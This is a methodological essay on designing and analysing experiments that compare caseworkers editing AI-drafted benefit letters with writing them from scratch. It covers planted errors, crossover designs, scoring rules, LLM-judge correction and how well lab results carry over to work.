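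When comparing editing with writing from scratch, it is easy to overlook what each text is required to include. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors in India answered 144 patients' questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited an AI draft, and a third gave the AI instructions for changing its draft. Other doctors rated the answers without knowing how they had been produced. They gave 14 ratings of "harmful" to the answers written from scratch, seven to the edited ones and five to those changed by instruction. But the answers written from scratch averaged 90 characters and the edited ones 335. One poorly rated answer told a patient to resume daily activities after surgery and included no precautions. The draft may have reminded doctors to include warnings, or the doctors writing from scratch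 may have given the short replies they were used to giving.

The office should give both arms the same list of what a letter must contain, such as the decision, the amount, the start date, the reason and the appeal deadline, so that every letter has the same required points to get right. False statements about anything else should count separately, so that errors in a long letter's unnecessary claims are still recorded. Dividing errors by the number of words wouldn't make the comparison fair, because padding a letter would improve its score.

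Time limits can favour either arm. If everyone gets ten minutes per letter, the from-scratch writers may have to rush, while the editors have time left to check. It's usually better to let people take as long as they need and report time and errors together, since a time saving alone isn't enough to compare the two methods. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists reported that AI assistance cut the time they needed for a CT report from 26 minutes to 13, but the researchers left diagnostic accuracy to a separate evaluation.

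The clock should start when the caseworker opens the case file, because a draft can move work from writing to reading. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* found that clinicians who used a draft spent less time writing but more time reading, so their total time was about the same. The clinicians also chose when to use a draft, and probably chose the good ones. Sharma and colleagues' results show how much such a choice matters. Editing averaged 28 seconds per answer, against 52 for writing, but doctors changed only 34 of the 144 drafts, and those averaged 50 seconds. The 34 were probably the worst drafts, so neither the 28-second nor the 50-second average alone shows how long careful editing takes.

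Both groups need practice in the method they'll use. The doctors in Sharma and colleagues' study practised on five questions in each condition, and the novices in Do and colleagues' study watched recordings of a professional working both ways. In an office that has used AI drafts for two years, caseworkers may be out of practice at writing letters. The office should test them as they are if it wants to know what would happen if it switched the software off tomorrow, but it should first give them time to get used to writing again if it is deciding whether to keep the software for the next ten years.

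Some people may refuse to work without AI. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how much AI speeds up software developers, more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without it. METR thinks this probably made its estimate of the speed-up too low. The caseworkers who depend most on the drafts could similarly avoid an experiment that might put them in the from-scratch group. If they drop out after learning their group, the groups are no longer comparable. In Takayama and colleagues' trial, four of 21 physicians dropped out, but none of them knew their group yet, so they can't have left because they disliked it.

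### Having the same people edit and write

In a crossover design, each person works under both conditions. A caseworker might write ten letters from scratch and then edit ten AI drafts, while a colleague does the same tasks in the opposite order. Each person is compared with herself, so differences in how careful people are largely cancel out.

A crossover experiment, in which each person both writes and edits, can need far fewer people than an experiment with separate groups. Suppose the correlation between a person's average number of errors when writing and when editing is *r*, and both averages vary equally from person to person. If everyone does the same number of letters in each condition they are assigned, a crossover needs only (1 − *r*) ÷ 2 times as many people for the same precision. With *r* at 0.5, 30 caseworkers who each write ten letters and edit ten give as precise a comparison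 as 120 caseworkers who each do ten letters, half of them writing and half editing. However, the 30 each have to finish twice as many letters and may get tired.

The main danger is carry-over, when the first condition affects how people work in the second. The most obvious kind occurs when people see the same case twice. In *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) asked six cancer specialists to each answer 26 invented patient messages, then edit GPT-4's replies to the same messages. The specialists always wrote first, so they had already decided what to tell the patient when they saw a draft. This should have made bad drafts easier to spot than in ordinary work.

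The edited replies nevertheless stayed close to the drafts. The specialists' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. Compared with the specialists' replies, the drafts had more education and self-care advice, but were less likely to tell the patient to come in. Editing also raised the specialists' agreement about what a reply should cover from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues suggest that physicians may have adopted the AI's assessment instead of using the AI to phrase their own.

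That may be right, but the specialists may also have found the extra material useful. According to a press release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, the specialists considered 58% of the drafts acceptable without editing. Agreement also doesn't show that the replies were accurate, since six people who accept the same wrong draft agree perfectly. The paper's figures on harm (a risk of severe harm in 7.1% of the assessments and of death in 0.6%) are for the unedited drafts, so they don't show whether the edited replies were safer than the ones the specialists had written themselves.

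People can carry knowledge from one task to the next even when they use the same method for both. Takayama and colleagues' physicians always prepared the summary before the referral for the same patient. With AI, summaries took about a minute less and referrals about a minute more, although either difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that referrals vary more and suit fixed templates less well. Or physicians who had written the summary themselves may have already known the record by the time they started the referral, while those who had edited a draft still had some reading to do. Varying the order would help separate these explanations.

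Carry-over can last after people stop using AI. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports another trial, in which some of about 100 law students had AI help in the early stages of an assignment. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, those students did better later even without the AI. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, thinks the AI had helped them understand the legal framework.

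Something similar could make AI drafts look less useful than they are. Suppose caseworkers make 0.30 errors per letter when they write from scratch and 0.22 when they edit. Those who edit first learn what a good letter looks like, and then make only 0.24 errors when they write from scratch. If half of the caseworkers edit first, the from-scratch average falls to 0.27. The measured benefit of the drafts is then 0.05 errors per letter, although the true benefit to someone who hasn't seen them is 0.08.

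The office can limit carry-over by never giving anyone the same case file twice and by varying which files come with drafts. With two sets of files and two orders, this takes four groups:

| Group | First ten letters | Second ten letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write, set A | Edit, set B |
| 2 | Write, set B | Edit, set A |
| 3 | Edit, set A | Write, set B |
| 4 | Edit, set B | Write, set A |

Every file then appears equally often in each condition and in each half of the experiment. The office should also compare the groups on their first ten letters alone, which can't contain carry-over from the other condition. This comparison is less precise, but if its result is very different, the office should be wary of the combined result. Another option is to assign the tool at random for each task, as Barry (2024) describes in *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, the registration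 of the first law-student trial. The frequent switching this causes spreads the carry-over around but doesn't remove it.

A crossover design, in which each caseworker does both tasks, suits the comparison between editing clean drafts and writing from scratch. Caseworkers who edit drafts with planted errors should be a separate group, because their suspicion could carry over to later tasks and a week's break won't make them forget the errors.

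### When editing beats writing from scratch

Once the office has counted all the errors, editing an AI draft leaves fewer errors per letter than writing from scratch if:

draft errors × retention rate + new errors < from-scratch errors

New errors are the ones that people introduce while editing. In Do and colleagues' study, for example, one participant changed "chili sauce" to "ketchup", although the video showed only an unidentified red sauce.

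Suppose caseworkers leave in 40% of a draft's errors, add 0.1 new errors per letter, and make 0.3 errors per letter when they write from scratch.

| Errors per draft | Left in after editing | New errors | Total after editing | Total from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1.3 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

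Editing wins at 0.3 errors per draft and loses at one. The break-even point is the number of from-scratch errors minus the number of new errors, divided by the retention rate:

(0.3 − 0.1) ÷ 0.4 = 0.5 errors per draft

If editors introduced 0.3 new errors per letter, even a perfect draft could only equal writing from scratch.

Suppose the office's software makes 0.3 natural errors per draft. If the office plants no errors, editing leaves 0.22 errors per letter and writing from scratch leaves 0.30. If it plants one error in every fifth letter, the drafts contain 0.5 errors on average and the two methods tie. If it plants one in every letter, the drafts contain 1.3 errors on average and editing leaves twice as many as writing from scratch. The caseworkers are equally good in all three cases, so the result depends on how many errors the experimenter chooses to plant.

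The office should therefore judge the software by the clean-draft arm. It can still use the arm with planted errors to measure the retention rate, the share of errors that caseworkers leave in. Combining that rate with the natural error rate from its audit lets the office predict how better or worse software would perform. But people may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so the office should also repeat the calculation with a higher retention rate. At 0.3 errors per draft, editing keeps its advantage over writing from scratch until caseworkers leave in about two-thirds of the errors.

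The result also depends on whether people may throw a bad draft away. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to count the errors in 1,570 AI drafts of replies to patients. The 132 drafts that clinicians used had an average of 0.27 errors, and the 1,438 that they discarded had 0.69. If the office uses the overall average of 0.65 in its sum, it gets 0.36 errors after editing, which is worse than writing from scratch. If it uses the average for only the drafts that clinicians used, it gets 0.21, which is better. If caseworkers can delete a draft and start again at work, they should be able to do so in the experiment. The office should then count every letter they finish in the editing arm, including those they wrote themselves.

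Some kinds of error were slightly more common in the drafts that clinicians used, including failing to tell the patient to seek more urgent care. Clinicians were apparently good at rejecting drafts with the wrong patient's name but less good at noticing subtle clinical mistakes. The office should therefore do the calculation separately for serious errors. Suppose a draft contains 0.05 serious errors on average, caseworkers leave in 60% of them and add 0.01, and people writing from scratch make 0.03. Editing then leaves 0.04 serious errors per letter, a third more than writing from scratch, even if it leaves far fewer errors in total.

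The sums treat each rate as known, but an experiment only estimates them. With 60 caseworkers in each arm and ten letters each, rates of 0.30 errors per letter from scratch and 0.22 when editing would mean about 180 errors against 132. This result would not be conclusive if a caseworker's letters resemble each other as much as the section on the number of errors assumed, because the 95% margin for the difference would be about 0.10 errors per letter and the difference is only 0.08. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, the office would need about 180 caseworkers in each arm, or about 90 in total in a crossover with *r* at 0.5.

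## How should the edited documents be scored and analysed?

A caseworker might think the earnings figure in a letter looks odd and delete the whole sentence. This removes the planted error, but the claimant can no longer see which earnings the office used. The office needs a rule for scoring cases like this, and should write it before anyone opens the first finished letter.

### Six outcomes for a planted error

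The draft in this example contains the sentence "We used your monthly earnings of 1,420 to work out your payment", but the payslip shows 1,240.

| Outcome | What the finished letter contains | Is it right on this point? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | "We used your monthly earnings of 1,240 to work out your payment." | Yes |
| Deleted | No such sentence | Nothing false, but incomplete if the rules require the figure |
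| Softened | "We used your monthly earnings of around 1,400 to work out your payment." | No |
| Flagged | "We used your monthly earnings of 1,420 [check payslip] to work out your payment." | Not unless someone acts on the note |
| Kept | The original sentence, or a rewording that still has 1,420 | No |
| Replaced by another error | "We used your monthly earnings of 1,204 to work out your payment." | No |

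Suppose that caseworkers corrected 54 of 120 planted errors, kept 42, and deleted, softened, flagged or replaced the other 24, with six in each category. The office could report a retention rate of 35% by counting only the errors they kept, or 55% by counting every error they didn't correct.

The retention rate should include the errors that caseworkers kept or softened, which here gives 40%. Replacing a planted error with another error, or deleting something the rules require, still leaves the claimant with a bad letter, but the caseworker made these mistakes, so they should count as new errors. Counting them as retained too would penalise editing twice in the comparison with writing from scratch. A flagged error counts as retained if letters normally go straight to claimants, but not if a supervisor resolves the notes first. The office should publish all six counts so that readers can apply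 a different rule.

Planted omissions need slightly different definitions. If the draft lacks the appeal deadline, "corrected" means the caseworker added the right date, "replaced" means she added a wrong one, and "softened" might mean she wrote something like "you can appeal within a limited time". "Deleted" doesn't apply, because there is nothing to delete. The office also needs a rule for partial corrections. If the wrong figure appears twice and the caseworker fixes it once, the letter contradicts itself, and the safest score is "kept".

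### New errors, false alarms and time

Scorers also have to check every other statement that the caseworker changed or added. Rewording a correct statement without changing its meaning is neither an error nor a false alarm. Adding "please confirm" to a correct rent figure is a false alarm, and changing the figure to a wrong one is both a false alarm and a new error.

The amount of editing can't replace these counts, as the Dutch and Italian translations showed. Changing 1,420 to 1,240 and changing it to 1,204 both have an edit distance (the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or substitute) of two. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), 81 people edited AI drafts of texts such as wedding vows to make them sound more personal. They had supplied the facts beforehand, and the researchers were interested only in their changes of style. People can therefore edit a draft heavily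 without checking any facts.

The analysis should include editing time as well as error counts, because a warning that halves the retention rate but doubles the time per letter may not be worthwhile. A few letters always take very long, perhaps because a phone call interrupted the editor, so it's better to compare medians or analyse the logarithm of the time than to use plain averages.

### Hiding the arm from the scorers

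Scorers who know that a letter started as an AI draft may look harder for mistakes in it. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, people rated 18 pieces of music and guessed who had composed them. Pieces they attributed to AI scored about 0.8 points lower than those they attributed to people, after adjusting for who had really composed them. This doesn't prove that the belief lowered the rating, because listeners may have disliked a piece first and then attributed it to AI, but it is still reason enough to hide from scorers which arm of the experiment each letter came from.

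The office should remove tracked changes, author names, file names and time stamps, give all the letters the same layout, and mix letters from all the arms in random order. It should also put margin comments and bracketed notes into a standard form. It can't remove the writing style without changing the letter, so it should ask scorers to guess each letter's origin and report how often they were right.

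In *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026), 21 experts assessed plans for handling research data and guessed whether a person or an AI model had written each one. Fifteen recognised the plan by Llama, Meta's model, as AI-written, but only three recognised the one by GPT. Three is well below what chance would give, so the experts weren't guessing at random but took the GPT plans for human work. Any prejudice against AI would therefore have favoured GPT. The experts also found far fewer errors in the GPT plans than in the human ones (48 against 147). The GPT plans may simply have been better, but the scoring wasn't effectively blind, because consistently wrong beliefs about who wrote a text can bias scores just as correct ones can.

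Two kinds of scorer are useful. One group checks whole letters from every arm against the case files without knowing which errors the office planted. Someone else, with a list of the planted errors, assigns the six outcomes. Comparing their results shows how reliably the first group finds errors. If it finds only 85% of the planted errors still in the letters, it has probably missed some of the natural errors too.

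At least two people should score a good share of the letters independently. The percentage of cases in which they agree can mislead when errors are rare. If two scorers each call 10% of statements wrong at random, they still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

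If the scorers agree on 91% of the statements and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.5, which is a much weaker result than 91% suggests. They should settle their disagreements before they learn which arm each letter came from.

### Correcting for an imperfect AI judge

Expert scoring is slow. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from reviews of scientific papers, which took 469 hours, or nearly ten minutes per criticism. Many researchers therefore use an AI model as the judge. Litvak did this but had to revise the method several times because the AI agent that built it kept matching reviews to planted errors too simplistically.

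Two numbers describe such a judge. Its sensitivity (a different quantity from the *d′* of signal detection theory) is the share of truly corrected errors that it recognises as corrected. Its specificity is the share of uncorrected errors that it recognises as uncorrected. The correction rate that it reports is then

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

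true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Teo and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to judge whether AI-written reviews had identified the planted contradictions. They picked out 50 reviews that had done so, and o3 recognised this 86.8% of the time. On reviews of unmodified papers, where the right answer was always no, it was right 99.9% of the time. Taking these figures as sensitivity and specificity, an observed correction rate of 60% implies

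(0.60 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.868 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.69

So the editors would really have corrected about 69% of the errors, and the share left uncorrected would be 31% instead of 40%.

The office shouldn't apply these figures to its letters, because o3 was judging whether AI reviews mentioned a contradiction, which is a different task from recognising that an edited sentence is now true. With fifty reviews, the sensitivity is also uncertain by nearly ten percentage points either way, which alone would put the 69% anywhere from about 62% to 77%. An unmodified paper is also an easy test of specificity. When Teo and colleagues gave o3 longer outlines of the same papers, which touched on more of the disputed points, its accuracy fell to 97.4%.

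An imperfect judge can overestimate a rate as well as underestimate it. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show that a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above. They recommend having people score a sample of the same material to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from that sample.

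By their formula, if people scored 100 corrected and 100 uncorrected errors and found that the judge had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%, an observed rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 6 points, even if the judge scored a million letters. An office with 120 planted errors per arm should therefore score them all by hand. A judge is more useful for finding new errors, since 600 letters with 20 statements each would give 12,000 statements to check.

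But some judges miss too many problems for the formula to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes one that detected only about a fifth of the kinds of problem in conversations with AI agents that handled transactions. In one batch it reported no problems, and the formula can't correct that result because zero divided by a fifth is still zero. According to the paper, the sensitivity and the observed rate must also use the same unit, so the office can't use a judge's sensitivity per error to correct the share of letters with at least one error.

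Comparisons between arms are even riskier, because a judge may be better at scoring one arm's letters than another's. Suppose 30% of the letters in both the editing arm and the from-scratch arm contain a new error. If the judge catches 90% of these errors in edited letters and 70% in letters written from scratch, the office will measure error rates of 27% and 21% and conclude that editing introduces more errors.

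Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case that was much worse. On a set of biology questions, one AI model was 4.8 points more accurate than another, but a judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity widened the deficit to 33 points, because the judge was far worse at grading the better model's answers. When the judge was measured separately for each model, the same formula no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but its interval ran from −64 to +53 points. Another method correctly put the better model ahead but overestimated the gap. The office should therefore measure its judge separately in each arm, and go back to human scorers if the judge does badly in either.

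### A model with people and errors

Suppose that half of the caseworkers saw a warning, and each planted error has a final score of 1 if it stayed in the letter and 0 if it didn't. A logistic regression can estimate the effect of the warning while allowing for careful and careless caseworkers and for easy and hard errors:

log odds that error *j* stays in caseworker *i*'s letter = *a* + *b* × warned*ᵢ* + person*ᵢ* + error*ⱼ* + *w*ⱼ × warned*ᵢ*

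The log odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the error stays to the chance that it doesn't, so 50% becomes 0 and 31% becomes −0.8. The term warned*ᵢ* is 1 for caseworkers who saw the warning and 0 for the rest. The baseline is *a*, and *b* is the average effect of the warning. If *a* is 0 and *b* is −0.8, the warning lowers the retention rate of a typical error with a typical caseworker from 50% to 31%. For an easy error whose own term is −1.5, the same warning lowers the rate from 18% to 9%. The office should convert the results back to percentages, since few managers are used to log odds.

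The terms person*ᵢ* and error*ⱼ* are random effects, which means the model treats each caseworker and each error as a draw from a larger population and estimates how much they vary. The person term serves the same purpose as the design effect in the section on the number of errors. If each faulty letter contains one planted error, the error term also absorbs anything about the letter that makes errors easier or harder to find.

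The last term, *w*ⱼ, lets the warning's effect vary from error to error. In a crossover, each caseworker works under both conditions, so the model can also let the effect vary by caseworker. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, give code for a model with all four kinds of variation, using reaction times to words as the example.

Small experiments often have too little data to fit the full model. In *Word superiority and sentence superiority effects in post-cued letter-in-string identification*, researchers had 64 participants and 40 items per condition, but the software could fit their model only after they left out the variation in effects between items. The office will have much less data, so it should decide beforehand which terms to drop. If it drops *w*ⱼ, it will overstate how certain its result is for errors it didn't plant.

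### Why three errors are too few

Testing 1,000 caseworkers on three planted errors would show very precisely how often people miss those three, but little about errors in general.

Suppose retention rates vary between errors with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With *k* errors drawn at random from the kinds that matter, the standard error of the average retention rate is at least 20 ÷ √*k*, however many people take part. The table gives the smallest possible 95% margins. The last column is the realistic one because the office would have to estimate the standard deviation from the same few errors.

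| Planted errors | Margin if the office knew the standard deviation | Margin if it has to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±23 points | ±50 points |
| 10 | ±12 points | ±14 points |
| 20 | ±9 points | ±9 points |
| 40 | ±6 points | ±6 points |

Psychologists call the mistake of ignoring differences between test items the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, after a 1973 paper by Herbert Clark. Researchers would test people on a few nouns and verbs, allow for differences between people but not between words, and draw conclusions about nouns and verbs in general. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that in extreme cases false positives were at least ten times as common as intended, so an intended rate of 5% would become 50% or more.

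Ignoring the variation between stimuli becomes a bigger problem as participants are added. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) simulated brain-scanning experiments whose stimuli varied moderately in their effects. Allowing for that variation reduced the standardised effect by an average of 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. More participants reduce the uncertainty about people, so an analysis that ignores the stimuli gives an increasingly precise estimate of a result that depends on which stimuli the researchers happened to choose. Giving different participants different stimuli helps, which is another reason to prepare 20 errors and give each caseworker a different pair.

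A comparison between groups depends less on which errors were planted than a retention rate does. If warned and unwarned caseworkers get the same three errors, the difficulty of those errors largely cancels out, but the warning may still work differently on other errors. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, everyone saw the same three planted errors, and the regression had random effects for participants only. Its results are therefore evidence about those three errors, and recruiting many more participants wouldn't have changed that.

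*The generalizability crisis* extends the argument to tasks and research sites. An experiment with ten case files in one benefits office gives little information about other offices, whichever regression is used to analyse the data.

### Weighting by severity

Suppose two groups each edit drafts containing a total of 60 serious errors and 60 minor ones. Group A leaves in 10 serious and 40 minor errors, and group B leaves in 25 of each. Both have a retention rate of 42%. If a serious error counts five times as much as a minor one, group A's weighted rate is (10 × 5 + 40) ÷ (60 × 5 + 60), or 25%, while group B's is still 42%.

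The factor of five is a judgment. Even on a ready-made scale such as Taylor and colleagues' 0-to-5 harm rating, a 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 2. The office should fix the weights before it sees any results, and always report serious and minor errors separately alongside the weighted score. New errors also need severity ratings, from people who don't know which arm the errors came from.

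### Fixing the analysis in advance

The 120 planted errors at the start of this section could give five different retention rates, depending on which outcomes the office counts along with the errors that caseworkers kept. The option to weight by severity doubles that to ten, and the option to exclude caseworkers who guessed the purpose doubles it again to 20. An office that can choose among these rates after seeing the results will be tempted to pick the one it likes best. Preregistration prevents this by fixing the choice in advance. The plan should name the main outcome, the severity weights, the exclusions, the regression and its simpler fallback, and the number of caseworkers.

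Even a planned analysis can be carried out incorrectly. In the raw results of Ghosh and colleagues, people who had to identify the AI's assumptions gave the most accurate feedback of the four groups. In the regression, their feedback was the least accurate, with less than half the control group's odds of being right, and the order of the other groups was also reversed. The paper nevertheless describes the two results as consistent. The most likely explanation for the reversal is that someone swapped the codes for right and wrong answers in one of the analyses.

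The office could catch a slip like this by running its analysis first on invented data in which the warning clearly helps, and then on invented data in which it does nothing. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) tested every analysis script this way before running it on the real results. It also recorded a hash of each plan, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the plan later.

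### Showing that two methods are equally safe

If the difference between two arms isn't statistically significant, the drafts may be as safe as writing from scratch, or the experiment may have been too small to show that they aren't. Acosta and colleagues' pilot with radiologists, for example, was too small.

The same inference can be better justified in a larger study. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in machine-learning papers and tested whether AI reviewers found more of them when the authors seemed to come from prestigious universities. The odds of finding an error were 1.09 times as high, with a *p*-value of 0.19, and Alharbi concluded that the authors' identity had no influence. These figures imply a 95% interval from about 0.96 to 1.24. Starting from a detection rate of 12%, the upper end would be an increase of less than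 three percentage points. The interval, rather than the *p*-value, is therefore the reason to rule out a large effect.

To show that editing is about as safe as writing from scratch, the office should first decide how many extra errors per letter it would accept from editing. If it chooses 0.05, it can call editing acceptably safe only if the whole 95% interval for the difference in errors per letter (editing minus writing from scratch) lies below 0.05. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. An equivalence test also sets a limit on how much better editing can be.

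With 60 caseworkers in each arm, the margin of error for the difference in the previous section was about 0.10 errors per letter. Even if both arms averaged 0.30, the interval would run from −0.10 to 0.10, and the office couldn't rule out a difference twice the size it was willing to accept. To have an 80% chance of passing the test when the two methods really are equal, the office would need about 530 caseworkers in each arm, or about 265 in total in a crossover with *r* at 0.5.

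Equal safety is even harder to show for serious errors, because they are rarer and need a stricter limit. If scorers check 60 letters from different caseworkers and find no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 5%. This follows from the rule of thumb that the upper limit is three divided by the number of letters. To lower that upper limit to 0.5%, the office would need 600 such letters with no serious errors.

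## Do laboratory results predict what happens at work?

Suppose the benefits office finds in its experiment that caseworkers leave 40% of the planted errors uncorrected. It would like to conclude that they also leave about 40% of the errors in their ordinary work uncorrected.

Caseworkers may miss fewer errors at work than in the laboratory. No one can lose their rent money because of an invented letter, so caseworkers may not try as hard in the laboratory, and they have never dealt with the claimants in the case files. But they may also miss more errors at work. In the laboratory, they may take more care than usual because they know that researchers will read their letters. They also arrive rested and see more errors than the software normally makes. Only measurements in both settings can show which effects are larger.

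Nobody appears to have compared how the same people edit AI drafts in an experiment and at work. Several researchers have made this kind of comparison with radiologists reading mammograms, and their results conflict.

### Radiologists tested in both settings

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, describe the experiment mentioned earlier in which mammographers missed 30% of cancers at work and 12% of the same cancers in a test. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old cases, half of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours. Of the 15 cancers that the group had missed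 at work, all six found the same seven, and each of the other eight was found by at least one radiologist.

The pattern was the same when Evans and colleagues counted only the clinical readings by those six radiologists, so the gap isn't due to comparing different people. But the two settings differed in much more than the share of cancers. The researchers explain that they couldn't avoid this, because radiologists would notice if half of a clinic's patients suddenly had cancer, and a laboratory test with 1% cancers would need thousands of normal cases.

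Radiologists may have been more reluctant to call a case abnormal when cancer was rare. At work they wrongly flagged 20% of the normal cases, against 27% in the test. By the signal-detection formulas given earlier, a change in criterion that lowers false alarms from 27% to 20% should raise misses only from 12% to about 17%. The other 13 points of the increase in misses would have to come from something that made radiologists worse at telling cancers from normal tissue, such as interruptions or hurry. However, the 20% is based on only 50 normal cases. If the true rate were 11%, which is the low end of the plausible range, the change in criterion would explain nearly the whole increase.

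In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur, Bandos and colleagues found the opposite. Nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms in a laboratory, some of which they had already read in the clinic. They performed significantly better in the clinic, and their performance varied less from one radiologist to another. If editing is similar, an experiment will exaggerate the differences between caseworkers, which is a reason not to use it to rank them.

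Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, suggest that Gur and colleagues' radiologists did better in the clinic because they had computer-aided diagnosis there but not in the laboratory. Soh and colleagues tried to give readers the same information in both settings. They tested each of ten expert readers on 200 mammograms from that reader's own past work. When readers had the patient's earlier images, their test decisions agreed with their original decisions at 0.72 to 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Another group read one set twice under identical conditions, and their two sets of decisions agreed at 0.77. Test decisions therefore matched clinical decisions almost as closely as they would have matched decisions in a repeat test.

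Readers in Soh and colleagues' study also tended to find more cancers in the tests than they had in the clinic, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. The choice of cases could have caused this. Each set was meant to contain ten cancers that the reader had caught and ten that she had missed. If she has an 80% chance of catching any of these cancers, she should find about 16 of the 20 on a second reading, and her detection rate will seem to have risen from 50% to 80% even though her skill hasn't changed. Real cancers vary in difficulty, so the apparent rise would be smaller, but the office would have the same problem if it tested caseworkers on errors they had previously missed.

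Where people take a test may not matter much. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 325 readings of test sets at workshops with 237 at radiologists' own clinics and found no significant overall difference. The radiologists weren't randomly assigned to a place, and in both places they knew they were taking a test. Running the experiment at caseworkers' own desks may therefore do little to make it resemble ordinary work.

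### Stakes, liability and pay

Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed more cancers at work than in a test, although the researchers would have expected apparently real patients to motivate the radiologists more. The risk of harming someone may still have made the radiologists check more carefully, but not enough to make up for the other differences between work and the test.

False alarms have consequences too. In the Australian screening programme that Soh and colleagues studied, national standards suggest recalling no more than 10% of women after a first screening and 5% after later ones, so readers had a reason to hold back at work that they didn't have in the tests. Soh and colleagues considered whether this explained the higher detection rate in the tests, but then the tests should also have produced more false alarms, and they didn't. In the benefits office, a caseworker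 who queries a correct letter delays someone's payment. An experiment that lets her query anything without consequences may make her look more careful than she is at work.

There is little evidence on how legal liability affects editing, but the Romanian survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* suggests that it could affect who uses AI drafts. Of the hospital staff who regularly used AI for documentation, 25% feared legal liability, compared with 50% of the others. The regular users also trusted AI output more. Where using the software is voluntary, an experiment that recruits from the whole staff may therefore include many cautious people who would never edit an AI draft at work. The office should recruit people who use the software, or report users' results separately.

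Pay is easier to study because experimenters can vary it. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that compared different levels of performance pay. The most common result was no change in average performance. When pay did make a difference, this was usually because experimenters had introduced performance pay where there had been none. Increasing an existing reward was less likely to help.

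Pay may improve how well people check documents. Camerer and Hogarth cite another review, by Bonner, Young and Hastie, which found that pay often helps with tasks that need little skill and where more effort improves results, such as spotting typos. Checking a figure against a payslip is similar, but deciding whether a letter applies the right rule takes knowledge that a bonus can't supply.

Pay might also help more with omissions than with false statements. In a study by Libby and Lipe, people tried to remember 28 checks that an auditor might look for in a company. Those paid for each correct answer recalled 12.0 on average, against 9.8 for those paid a flat fee. When the task was to recognise the same checks on a list, those paid per correct answer scored 16.3 and those paid a flat fee scored 15.8. A caseworker looking for an omission has to recall what the letter should contain, but she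 can recognise a false statement when she reads it. This is only an analogy, but it's a reason to report the two kinds of error separately if the experiment offers a bonus.

A bonus can also make people interfere with something that already works. In an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, students predicted who had won honours with the help of a formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid students mostly followed it and got 66% right, while paid students tended to abandon it and got 63%. Caseworkers offered a bonus might similarly rewrite correct sentences.

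The simplest policy is to pay caseworkers their normal wage for time spent on the experiment. If the office suspects that they aren't trying, it can offer a randomly chosen half a bonus for entirely correct letters. Much lower retention in the bonus group would suggest that the others weren't trying as hard as they could, but it wouldn't show how hard they try at work. Using volunteers complicates this because, as Camerer and Hogarth point out, people who volunteer for experiments are probably more motivated than most.

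### Time, tiredness and rare errors

People may also spend longer on a draft in an experiment than at work. According to *For the record*, clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note, but a doctor with a full waiting room may not have that long.

The office can compare the time per letter in the experiment with the times its software records in ordinary use. If caseworkers spend six minutes on a letter in the experiment and three at work, the retention rate reflects more thorough editing than usual. The office could then give a random half of the participants only the usual three minutes. Comparing the two groups would show how much the extra time matters, although a visible countdown may be more stressful than an ordinary backlog.

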